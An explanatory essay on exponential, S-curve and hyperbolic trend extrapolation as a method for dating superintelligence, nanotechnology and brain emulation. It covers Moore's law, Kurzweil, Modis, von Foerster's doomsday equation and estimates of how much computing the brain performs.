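# Exponential extrapolation as a forecasting error: superintelligence, nanotechnology and mind uploading

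## How a trend line is turned into a date

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster measures how fast a quantity has grown, assumes it will keep growing in the same way, and calculates when it will reach a given level. For several decades, people have used this method to predict when technologies that nobody has built yet will arrive. The quantity is usually computing power, and the level is usually an estimate of how much computing the human brain does. The roboticist Hans Moravec stated plainly in *Power and Presence* (1998) that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive.

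Three technologies often appear in such forecasts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including science and social skills. Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed manufacture of objects by machines, called assemblers, that would place molecules one by one. Brain emulation is software that reproduces how a particular brain works closely enough to behave as that brain does. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom describe the basic method as scanning the brain's structure in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running it on a suitable computer. Mind uploading is the emulation of a particular person's brain, intended to preserve that person's mind.

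### Exponential growth and the date formula

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same factor in every equal period. A town that grows by 7% a year is growing exponentially and doubles about every ten years, while a town that gains 1,000 people a year is growing linearly. Exponential growth can also be slow. Savings at 1% interest grow exponentially but take about 70 years to double.

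The speed of exponential growth is usually expressed as a doubling time. Forecasters who deal with very large increases often prefer the decade time, the time a quantity takes to rise tenfold. ("Decade" here means a factor of ten, not ten years.) A tenfold rise takes about 3.3 doublings, so a computer trend that doubles every 18 months has a decade time of five years, and one that doubles every two years has a decade time of about 6.6 years.

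On an ordinary graph, an exponential curve stays close to the bottom axis for a long time and then rises steeply. The apparent takeoff is an effect of how the graph is drawn, and stretching the vertical axis moves it to a different year. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100, and exponential growth becomes a straight line. Forecasters therefore draw their trends on this scale, where they can extend them with a ruler.

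Readers need some practice with logarithmic graphs. The economist Irving Fisher promised in 1917 that the logarithmic scale never misleads anyone accustomed to it. LSE's *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020) disputes this, because even specialised scientists do not seem to get used to the scale. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023) reports that experiments have given conflicting results about whether linear or logarithmic graphs cause more errors.

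The date itself comes from a short piece of algebra. Suppose a quantity stands at level L in the start year and has a decade time of D years. After t years it stands at L × 10^(t/D). Set that equal to the requirement, meaning the amount that the forecaster assumes is enough for the technology, and solve for t. The result is:

date = start year + decade time × log10(requirement / present level)

The logarithm is the number of tenfold increases still needed. For example, if a machine does 10^15 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s, a standard measure of computing speed) and the requirement is 10^18 FLOP/s, speed must rise a thousandfold, or three tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase takes five years (the decade time), the trend reaches the requirement in 15 years.

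Real machines covered that distance in 14 years, a decade time of about 4.6 years. IBM's Roadrunner was the first supercomputer to pass 10^15 FLOP/s, and TOP500's *June 2008* (2008) ranked it first in the world at 1.026 × 10^15. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first on the list to pass 10^18, with 1.102 × 10^18 in TOP500's *Highlights* (2022). The example is therefore close to what happened, but this is not evidence for the formula, because anyone can pick a good decade time afterwards. A forecaster in 2008 would have used the rate measured up to then. Sandberg and Bostrom found a decade time of 3.7 years in the same list for 1993 to 2008. Starting from Roadrunner, that rate puts the first 10^18 machine in the middle of 2019, three years too early.

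Published forecasts follow the same steps with other numbers. Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. He assumed that matching a brain requires 10^14 or 10^17 operations per second and that speed doubles every 12 or 18 months, and got dates for the hardware from 2004 to 2024. Sandberg and Bostrom expressed supercomputing power per dollar in calendar year t as 10.26 × 10^((t − 2008)/3.7) million FLOP/s, which is the same equation before solving for t.

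### Moore's law

The best-known trend in computing began as an observation about manufacturing cost, made in 1965 by Gordon Moore, who directed research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits. These chips carry many electronic components on one piece of silicon. Adding components to a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them, but past a certain number, so many chips are faulty that the cost per component rises again. At any given time, therefore, there is a number of components per chip that makes the cost per component lowest.

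Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put the number of components per circuit at 50 and wrote that it had been doubling roughly every year. He expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975, a little over ten doublings. He based this on a line through five points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. He called the longer term "a bit more uncertain" and said only that he saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years. In 1975 he lengthened the expected doubling time to two years.

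Moore's law, in its usual modern form, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Many writers also apply the name to processor speed or computing power per dollar, and they give different doubling times. Bostrom pointed out both ambiguities and proposed using the name for growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, because engineers might find ways to increase computing power other than shrinking transistors. That quantity is a sensible choice, but forecasters still need to state the doubling time. A thousandfold increase takes about ten years if the doubling time is one year and about twenty if it is two, so a forecaster who cites only "Moore's law" leaves the date of such an increase uncertain by a decade.

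### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Moore described one industry over a few years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) claimed in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that technological progress as a whole speeds up exponentially, because people use the products of each stage to create the next. For example, engineers use existing computers to design new ones.

He turned this into a small model. Computing power per dollar is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power. A quantity whose growth is proportional to its own size grows exponentially, so the model yields an ordinary exponential trend. Kurzweil then added spending on computers, which also grows exponentially. Now the growth rate itself rises over time, and the curve bends upward even on a logarithmic scale. He called this "double" exponential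 growth. (The simplified formula he printed for it has the square of time in the exponent, which is slower growth than that. The curve he fitted to the data is a true double exponential.)

Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. By his reading, the doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by 2001. On his fitted curve, the time needed for a tenfold increase falls from nearly 14 years in 1900 to about four years in 2000. He estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. If the tenfold time stayed at its 2000 level, $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2028. Kurzweil's date of 2023 assumes that the tenfold time keeps shrinking along his curve.

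Kurzweil accepted that no single technology improves exponentially for ever. Each one, he wrote, follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, becomes rapid, and levels off as the technology reaches its limits. He expected transistors to stop shrinking no later than 2019. In his account, the larger trend continues because a new technology takes over as the old one nears its limit. He gave two reasons to expect this. The first was that computing had already passed from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits, and its growth had continued through all four changes. The second was his feedback argument that, as computing gets cheaper and more useful, people put more money into improving it and have better tools for doing so. His candidate for the next technology was three-dimensional circuitry, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes.

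The feedback argument gives people a reason to look for a successor technology. It gives much less reason to expect that they will find one on time or that it will improve at the old rate, and a forecast date depends on both. The record also includes only four changes of technology, and the choice of machines to plot may have affected the trend. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, relays a warning from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber about data selection in Kurzweil's graphs. The trend is a historical pattern with a plausible mechanism, so calling it a "law" overstates the evidence.

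### Why forecasters like the method

The strongest reason to use the formula is that people estimate exponential growth badly without it. Kurzweil complained that most people hold an "intuitive linear" view of progress and project the current pace forward. Experiments confirm that people underestimate exponential growth. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked 227 people, nearly all of them students at Swiss universities and none in mathematics, science or engineering, about an epidemic that starts with 974 cases. One group read that cases grow by 26% a day, and the other read that they double every three days, which is the same rate. Participants were told not to use a calculator. The correct figure after 30 days is about a million, but the median answer was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second. The study took place in March 2020, when exponential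 growth was widely covered in the news, and most participants correctly believed that other people would guess too low.

The result also supports describing growth in doubling times instead of percentage rates, which is roughly what the date formula does. People's tendency to underestimate exponential growth is a good reason to do the arithmetic, but it is not evidence that a given technology will follow an exponential curve.

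The method is also explicit. A reader who doubts a trend forecast can change one number or redo the calculation, which is impossible with an expert's hunch that something is "about 30 years off". Kurzweil heard a Nobel laureate say that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. He replied that since the rate of progress doubles every decade, a hundred years of progress at today's rate would take only 25 calendar years. A reader can find the small error in this answer only because Kurzweil showed his reasoning. If the rate doubles smoothly, the answer is about 30 years. He would get 25 by giving each decade, from its start, the rate it reaches only at its end.

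Another reason for forecasters' confidence is that the predicted date depends only weakly on the requirement. The date varies with the logarithm of the requirement, so a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only one decade time, the time the trend takes to grow tenfold. Bostrom estimated that such an error would shift the date by three to five years, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated about five, and Kurzweil wrote that errors of several factors of ten would shift his dates by relatively few years. The arithmetic is correct, but how much confidence it justifies depends on how many factors of ten are in doubt.

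### What has to be true for the date to hold

The formula will produce a year from any three numbers and a start date. That year is a forecast of a technology only if the forecaster has measured the right quantity. Computing speed is the right quantity only if a shortage of computing is holding the technology back. For brain emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom list three capabilities: scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model, and running the model. FLOP/s measures progress only in running the model.

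The date also depends on the curve keeping its shape and rate. Sandberg and Bostrom give their dates on the assumption "that Moore's law continues unchanged". This is a strong assumption, because the rate has varied in their own data. When they fitted processing power per dollar over separate 20-year stretches, the time for a tenfold increase clustered around 4.4, 8.7 and 3.5 years.

The date also depends on how much computing power the task requires. Hutter reports estimates for the brain that fall between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s. For emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom estimate 10^18 FLOP/s if a model of neurons and their firing is enough, and 10^22 if the model must also follow the electrical state of each part of the cell. With a tenfold increase in computing power every five years, those two estimates give dates 20 years apart.

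A date taken from a trend line assumes that no physical or economic limit will stop the growth before the curve reaches the required level. In 1998 Bostrom noted that a modern chip factory could cost over $2 billion and that funding would level out sooner or later. He thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, meaning that growth could continue after 2012 but the law would no longer be a reason to expect it.

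Finally, the method assumes that the technology will arrive once the requirement is met. The trend forecasters are more careful about this than many of the people who repeat their dates. Kurzweil called sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level machine intelligence, and Bostrom wrote that superintelligence needs software as well. Hutter, summarising the optimists' case, states the added assumption that software will not lag far behind. Sandberg and Bostrom label the column of dates in their tables "earliest year". If the hardware is necessary and the other assumptions hold, the formula gives an earliest year, but the technology may come much later or never. It can also come sooner if the requirement was set too high, or if engineers find a method that needs less computing than a brain does.

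## Choosing the data and the curve

Before measuring a decade time, a forecaster has to choose which quantity to plot, which years to cover, and which machines or events count as points. The result depends on these choices. The forecaster then has to choose a curve to fit to the points. An exponential, an S-curve and a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date can all pass close to the same points and still give forecast dates many decades apart.

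In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), the physicist and forecasting consultant Theodore Modis attacked Kurzweil on nearly all of these choices. He was reviewing *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which Kurzweil predicted a "singularity", a period of technological change too fast for people today to see past, for around 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* describes that date as largely an extrapolation from hardware, combined with a guess at how much machine computing would disrupt society. Modis had collected the data for one of the book's central charts.

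### Quantity, years and points

Modis noticed that Kurzweil finds his "double" exponential only when he divides computing power by price. He thinks that performance follows a rising S-curve and price follows a falling one, and that their ratio isn't necessarily a double exponential.

Computing per dollar can look for a while as if it is growing faster than exponentially. Suppose processor speed rises tenfold every decade, while prices stay flat for the first decade and then fall tenfold every decade. Speed per dollar rises tenfold in the first decade and a hundredfold in the second, so its line on a logarithmic graph gets steeper. But the growth rate has changed only once, and it will drop back when prices stop falling. A forecaster who sees an upward bend in computing per dollar should plot speed and price separately before assuming that the bend will continue.

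The choice of years can matter even more, and a longer record does not always give a better forecast. When Modis fitted an S-curve to world population in the twentieth century, he got a ceiling of 9 billion people. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he fitted another to estimates from the time of Christ to 2000, spaced 50 years apart, which was too coarse to show the recent slowdown. This time the ceiling was 1.75 trillion, reached around the year 2700. That is almost 200 times the first ceiling, from the same forecaster using the same type of curve for the same quantity. Modis conceded that forecasts for 2700 belong more in fiction than in science, but he would not rule the number out. The United Nations now expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Space Daily's *We often assume humanity will keep multiplying* (2026). If that is right, the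 ceiling from the twentieth-century data was somewhat too low, and the one from the longer record was far too high.

Kurzweil's chart, built on Modis's data, plots major events in the history of the universe, life and technology against the time that passed before the next event. The gaps shrink from billions of years to a few years. Readers might suspect that the events were hand-picked. The obvious defence is that no single person picked them, since Kurzweil combined 15 lists, which he presented as independent.

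Modis replied that they were not. One of the 15 was his own average of 13 of the others. Another had come to him without dates, so he added them himself, and a third consisted of his own guesses. One list was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only one, the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic calendar", covered the whole span with dates.

Even 15 truly independent lists might share a bias. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) argues that the pattern of acceleration arises automatically when list makers tie their timelines to the present day. Suppose a historian picks one great event from about 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so history seems to accelerate towards the present. A historian who did the same in 1800 would have found history accelerating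 towards 1800. Modis later raised this possibility about his own data, after someone told him he should have counted Facebook as a milestone on a par with the Internet. Collecting more lists does not remove the bias if all the list makers remember recent events best.

*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* treats a series of events like Kurzweil's as good enough to yield a rigorous date for the singularity, but faults him for plotting "time to next event", which made his diagrams hard to interpret. A better axis would make the arithmetic clearer, but it wouldn't change how people chose the events.

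Charts of computing have a firmer basis because they plot measurements of speed and price. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* calls Kurzweil's pages of logarithmic plots a wake-up call for readers who are not used to exponential change, but says he seems to have cherry-picked them and does not mention the many technologies that broke the pattern. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asked whether such trends work as predictive models or are a game of connect-the-dots.

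Selecting only technologies that improved quickly affects some claims more than others. For a ten-year extrapolation of the price of computing, it makes no difference that other technologies improved slowly. The selection matters much more for Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, because he uses it to argue that a new technology will take over whenever an old one stalls. Testing that argument would require counting the technologies that stalled and had no successor.

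### What a good fit proves

Kurzweil printed R² beside his exponential fits. This statistic runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the variation in the data the curve accounts for. Modis objected that a high R² does not show that the curve is the right one. He gave the example of a steep line and a nearly flat line, which correlate perfectly even though either would be a very poor approximation of the other.

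The complaint is sound, although the example is a little unfair, because no standard fitting procedure would choose the flat line for steep data. If evenly spaced, perfectly accurate points come from an S-curve that has climbed from about a millionth of its ceiling to half of it, a straight line through them on a logarithmic graph has an R² of 0.999. Yet by the last point the percentage growth rate has fallen by half, and the quantity can only double once more. When data rise through many factors of ten, almost any rising line has an R² close to 1.

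Modis recommended chi-squared instead, which adds up the squared differences between the curve and the data after scaling each by the error expected at that point. In 2012 he applied it to the gross domestic product of the United States, which Kurzweil had treated as exponential. The S-curve scored 1,112 and the exponential 3,250, where lower is better. The best S-curve always fits at least as well as the best exponential, because it has one more adjustable number, the ceiling, and matches an exponential when the ceiling is high enough. A threefold improvement is more than one extra number would normally produce, but the better fit still describes only the past.

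Chi-squared also requires an estimate of the error in each point, and Modis complained that Kurzweil gave none. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether a point off the line is a sign of a bend or a bad measurement.

### How an S-curve hides its ceiling

According to Modis, nothing in nature follows a pure exponential. Growth processes follow the logistic curve, the standard S-curve, which comes from a simple rule: the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply faster as there are more of them to breed, and then more slowly as the grass runs out. The formula is:

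X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t0)))

Here X is the quantity at time t, M is the ceiling, t0 is the midpoint (when the quantity reaches half the ceiling and its growth starts to slow), a sets how steep the curve is, and e is about 2.718.

Long before the midpoint, the S-curve is almost the same as the exponential M × e^(a(t − t0)). Call this the matching exponential. The gap between the two follows an exact rule, which takes a few lines to derive. Write u for e^(a(t − t0)). Then:

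- the matching exponential is M × u
- the S-curve is M × u / (1 + u)
- the S-curve divided by the exponential is 1 / (1 + u)
- the shortfall is therefore 1 − 1 / (1 + u), which equals u / (1 + u)

But u / (1 + u) is also X / M, the fraction of the ceiling that the quantity has reached. So an S-curve falls short of its matching exponential by that same fraction, which is 1% at 1% of the ceiling, 10% at 10%, and half at the midpoint. Modis tabulated the same gap as a percentage of the S-curve, which makes it 11.1% at 10% of the ceiling, 15% at 13%, and 100% at the midpoint.

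Modis thought most readers would accept a 15% gap as clear evidence that an S-curve had diverged from an exponential. At that point the ceiling is only about seven times the present level. In practice the gap is harder to see, because the forecaster has to fit the exponential to the same data, which lowers the fitted growth rate slightly and hides part of the early shortfall. In Modis's own example, an exponential described cumulative US oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve did. By the end of those 92 years, the S-curve had reached about 20% of its ceiling, leaving room for only a fivefold increase in the cumulative total.

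Two hypothetical quantities both stand at 1 today, and both began by doubling every two years, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. Their histories up to today differ by less than 1%, so measurements with errors of 5% could not separate them. If the requirement is 90, the quantity with the higher ceiling reaches it in about 13 years and the other in nearly 20. If the requirement is 200, the quantity with the higher ceiling reaches it in 16 years and the other never does.

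In 1994, Debecker and Modis measured how uncertain a fitted ceiling is with a Monte Carlo study, which repeats a calculation many times with random variations to see how much the result changes. According to Modis, their results mean the ceiling of 1.75 trillion people could be off by up to 75% either way at 90% confidence, a sevenfold range from about 0.44 to 3.1 trillion. The curve's turning point comes at half the ceiling, so this range spreads its date over about 2.8 of the curve's early doubling times.

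This is the error even for someone who has chosen the right kind of curve and the right data. The bottom of the range is almost 50 times the 9 billion ceiling that Modis got from the twentieth century. His error bars covered the scatter of the points but not the choice of years, which turned out to matter far more.

Data on computing constrain the ceiling even less. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, fitted S-curves to many random resamplings of a historical data set on computing power per dollar. By 2100, when nearly all the curves had clearly begun to level off, the middle 90% of them ranged from 1.3 × 10^9 to 3.0 × 10^46 million instructions per second per dollar, a factor of more than 10^37.

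S-curves sometimes forecast well. Modis fitted one to AIDS deaths in the United States up to 1988, when other forecasts ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic, and got a ceiling of 2.3% of all deaths. AIDS deaths levelled off near that share by 1995. His forecast for Internet use was less accurate. In 2005 he put the ceiling at 72% of the population in the United States and 67% in the European Union, but use in both has since gone well past those levels.

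According to Modis, Kurzweil answers the S-curve objection by saying that the exponential trends will start to level off only after the singularity, too late to affect the forecast. Kurzweil also argues that new technologies take over from old ones. Modis replied that a series of small S-curves is part of a larger one, which also levels off. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves.

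That is a fair reply, but the ceiling of the larger curve is as hard to locate as any other. Modis tried to estimate it from the "knee", the point where Kurzweil says an exponential turns explosive. He argued that in known cases the knee comes at 3% to 28% of the ceiling, so less than a hundredfold growth must remain after it. But he had shown in the same review that the knee is only an effect of the graph's scale. For world population, he put it at 28% of the ceiling if the population explosion began around 1950, and at 8% if it began in the seventeenth century. Kurzweil offers little evidence that the ceiling for computing is far away, and Modis offers only slightly better evidence that it is close.

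### Curves that reach infinity

Some forecasters choose a curve that grows faster than any exponential. The most famous example concerns people. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an article in *Science* with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

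N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The growth is hyperbolic, so as t approaches 2026.87 (13 November 2026), the denominator shrinks to zero and the population goes to infinity.

The mechanism behind the formula is more plausible than the result. Von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that people, unlike most animals, can communicate and work together, so a larger population copes better with its environment and grows at a faster rate. Willms gives the equation for this in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, and with the best-fitting numbers, the number of people added each year is roughly proportional to the square of the population. If the population doubles, its percentage growth rate doubles too, and the next doubling takes half as long. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*,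 calculated that the population, which was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

The formula worked well for more than three decades. A 1987 follow-up, listed by Stuart Umpleby of George Washington University, was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms notes that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the formula's decline began in about 1993. After that the error grew quickly. The formula gives 8 billion people in late 2003 and about 17 billion at the start of 2016. It gives infinity on 13 November 2026, when the real population was a little over 8 billion.

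The break had started much earlier. As Shendruk points out, the rate of population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the article came out, and birth rates then fell. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. In 1987 the total population still fit the formula very well, but a forecaster who checked the growth rate could have seen that the formula was failing. In any trend that describes a running total or a level, a change of course shows up in the rate long before it shows up in the total or level itself.

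TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported at the time that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite. Cohen explained that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that the original paper gave a margin of 5.5 years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to hold the population down.

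But the margin of 5.5 years has the same flaw as Modis's 75%. It measures how well the data fix the date if growth is hyperbolic with an exponent of 0.99 or very near it. *End of the world in 2026?* reports that a doomsday around 2100 also fits the population figures reasonably well if the exponent is 1.17. *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* adds a limit on resources to the same model and gets a reasonable fit with no doomsday. Both fits were judged by eye, so they prove little about which curve is best, but they show that the same data allow very different forecasts.

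A forecaster can end up with an infinite date without writing down a hyperbolic formula. It is enough to assume that each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before. Let the first doubling take T years and each later one take 10% less. The total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is:

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + 0.729T + ... = T / 0.1 = 10T

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first. If each takes 5% less time, they fit into twenty times that length. In general, the total time is the length of the first doubling divided by the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. In von Foerster's formula, each doubling is about 50% shorter, so the formula reaches infinity after about twice the length of the next doubling.

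A small difference in the percentage therefore has a large effect on the forecast but is hard to detect in early data. Suppose the first doubling takes two years. Five doublings, a 32-fold increase, take 8.2 years if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, 9.0 years if each takes 5% less, and 10 years if the doubling time is constant. A forecaster with slightly noisy data would struggle to tell the first two cases apart, but the first curve reaches infinity after 20 years and the second after 40.

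Shrinking doubling times also affect forecasts of finite growth. A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings. If the first doubling takes two years, the whole increase takes 40 years at a constant doubling time, 26 years if each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, and less than 18 years if each takes 10% less. Some AI forecasts use shrinking doubling times, so their dates depend heavily on a percentage that the forecaster has estimated from a short record.

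Modis fitted two curves to the same milestones, and their forecasts for the next one differed by 24 years. The accelerating curve, whose forecast dates have all passed, put the next milestone after the Internet and the human genome in 2009, and the following ones in 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 there would have been a new milestone every six days, with infinite change less than a year later. The S-curve put the next milestone in 2033 and the one after it in 2078. Modis preferred the S-curve, partly because he saw no obvious candidate for the 2009 milestone by 2012, but he admitted that it fitted the past only slightly better.

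Critics have also accused Kurzweil of extrapolating to infinity. *Appendix L* takes literally his suggestion that progress doubles in 14 years, then again in seven, and so on, which would fit infinitely many doublings into 28 years. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) answered this kind of criticism by saying that his singularity is not a point of infinity. He compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, which is difficult to see past from outside.

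The mathematics partly supports him. He fitted a true double exponential to computing data. The doubling times of such a curve keep shrinking, but by a smaller percentage each time. They are roughly proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and because the sum of that series grows without limit, the curve never reaches infinity at a finite date. Around the tenth doubling, however, each doubling takes about 9% less time than the last, which is very close to the 10% case above. A forecaster with data from only that stretch could not tell whether the curve reaches infinity.

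### When the S-curve gives the earlier date

In Sandberg's simulation of brain emulation, S-curves for computing power gave earlier dates than exponentials, even though S-curves eventually slow down. He generated 100,000 scenarios with random values for the computing requirement, the budget and the progress of brain science. Among the scenarios that reached emulation, the median date was 2064 when computing power followed S-curves and 2115 when it followed exponentials fitted to the same data.

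Sandberg explains that a pure exponential tends to follow the long-term trend of Moore's law and miss the faster growth after 2000. If computing per dollar improved slowly for much of the record and then sped up, the best-fitting exponential grows at roughly the average rate, and the forecaster applies that rate to the whole future.

Sandberg's S-curves are S-shaped on a logarithmic graph, so their percentage growth rate can rise before it falls, whereas that of an ordinary logistic curve only ever falls. His curves extend the recent fast growth for decades before slowing, and in many scenarios computing power passes the requirement before growth has slowed much. A forecaster who reports using "an S-curve" should therefore say whether it is S-shaped on an ordinary graph or a logarithmic one.

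An S-curve is therefore not always the cautious choice. Although its forecasts for the distant future are conservative, it can give optimistic ones for the next few decades, where most requirements fall. Which of Sandberg's curves was the better guide depends on whether the growth after 2000 was a lasting change or a temporary burst, which cannot be determined from the fit.

With the same data, the middle half of the arrival dates ran from 2053 to 2080 using S-curves and from 2101 to 2129 using exponentials. These ranges do not overlap, so the spread of dates around each median does not show how much the forecast depends on the choice of curve.

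Sandberg points out that a forecaster who tries to save the exponential by giving each stretch of the record its own rate can get almost any rate of progress, because the last break can go near the end of the data or even after it. He also found that curves steeper than his exponentials, including double exponential and hyperbolic ones, all gave roughly the same result as one another. With growth that fast, computing power stops limiting emulation, and the date depends on scanning and neuroscience instead.

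The 2064 median excludes the scenarios in which emulation never arrives. In 20% of the S-curve scenarios, computing power levelled off below what emulation requires. Including them moves the median to around 2070.

Sandberg repeated the exercise with an older data set by the economist William Nordhaus. The median date for the successful scenarios was 2059, five years earlier than before. But this time computing power never became sufficient in 51% of the scenarios, so there is no date by which half of all the scenarios succeed. Comparing only the medians would make the Nordhaus data look more optimistic because they leave out the scenarios that fail.

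## Estimating how much computing is needed

Sandberg drew the computing requirement for each of his scenarios at random. Most forecasters use one number, usually derived from the human brain, since the brain produces human thought with a finite amount of computing. The three main methods are to work out how much computing it takes to do the job of one small part of the brain and scale up, to count the signals that pass between neurons, or to add up the computing needed to simulate the brain's parts at a chosen level of detail. Published estimates range from 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second.

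### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand its task better than that of most neural tissue: it turns patterns of light into signals and sends them to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Moravec treated each fibre as reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to make one such detection, so the retina's work comes to:

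1,000,000 fibres × 100 instructions × 10 times per second = 10^9 instructions per second

He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

The last multiplication is the weakest step. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that he had earlier scaled the same retina figure by the number of neurons and got 10^13, a tenth as much. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares the brain with the retina by neurons, weight, volume, energy use and synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another), and gets ratios from 1,000 to a million. With Moravec's figure for the retina, that puts the brain anywhere from 10^12 to 10^15. The weight of a retina is also uncertain, since Moravec used 0.02 grams and another estimate is 0.4 grams.

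The retina also does more than detect edges and movement. It anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to different light levels and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the signals that real retinas send. Carlsmith calculated that such networks would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. He treats this as weak evidence for a higher requirement, because nobody had shown that the networks needed to be so large. But the retina probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain, so a figure based on it may leave out much of the computing needed for learning.

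Moravec counted computer instructions, which are only roughly interchangeable with floating-point operations. In Sandberg and Bostrom's data, the ratio between the two varies between machines by a factor of at least 100.

### Counting synapses and spikes

The most common method is to count signals. A neuron fires by sending an electrical pulse, called a spike, to its synapses, where it affects other neurons. Carlsmith, who has a background in philosophy and wrote his report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and multiplied three numbers:

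- The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, from about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each.
- Each synapse receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second.
- It takes 1 to 100 floating-point operations to calculate what one spike does at one synapse. One is enough if the spike simply adds a fixed amount to the voltage of the receiving neuron. A hundred leaves room for effects that change over time and for some kinds of learning.

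The low and high ends are then:

10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s

10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith budgeted 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which gives the same range for 100 billion neurons. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

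Kurzweil reached his figure of 2 × 10^16 by the same kind of count, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he based a similar rate on a "reset time" of five milliseconds, which limits how often a connection can act. Real neurons fire far less often. Carlsmith cites neuroscientist Peter Lennie's calculation that an average of only 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. At one spike per second, Kurzweil's 10^14 connections carry 10^14 signals per second, 200 times fewer than he assumed. His total still falls inside Carlsmith's range because he offset the high firing rate by assuming few connections and only one calculation per signal. Bostrom also assumed too high a rate, 100 signals per second at each synapse, in his estimate of 10^17.

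Many other authors have made similar counts, with results between about 10^12 and 10^17. Their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. As Carlsmith points out, the estimates differ mainly in the synapse counts and firing rates they use, so if the basic approach is wrong, they are all wrong.

Kurzweil later gave a separate, higher figure for simulating a particular person's brain. He allowed about 1,000 calculations for each signal at a synapse, to cover the complicated ways signals combine in a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive them. This raised his estimate from about 10^16 calculations per second to 10^19.

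### Simulating the brain at a chosen level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing it takes to run a brain emulation from what the simulation would have to keep track of. They listed levels of detail from whole brain regions down to quantum effects. For most levels, they multiplied the number of parts by the operations needed to update each part and by the number of updates per second. Each level in the table includes what the levels above it track.

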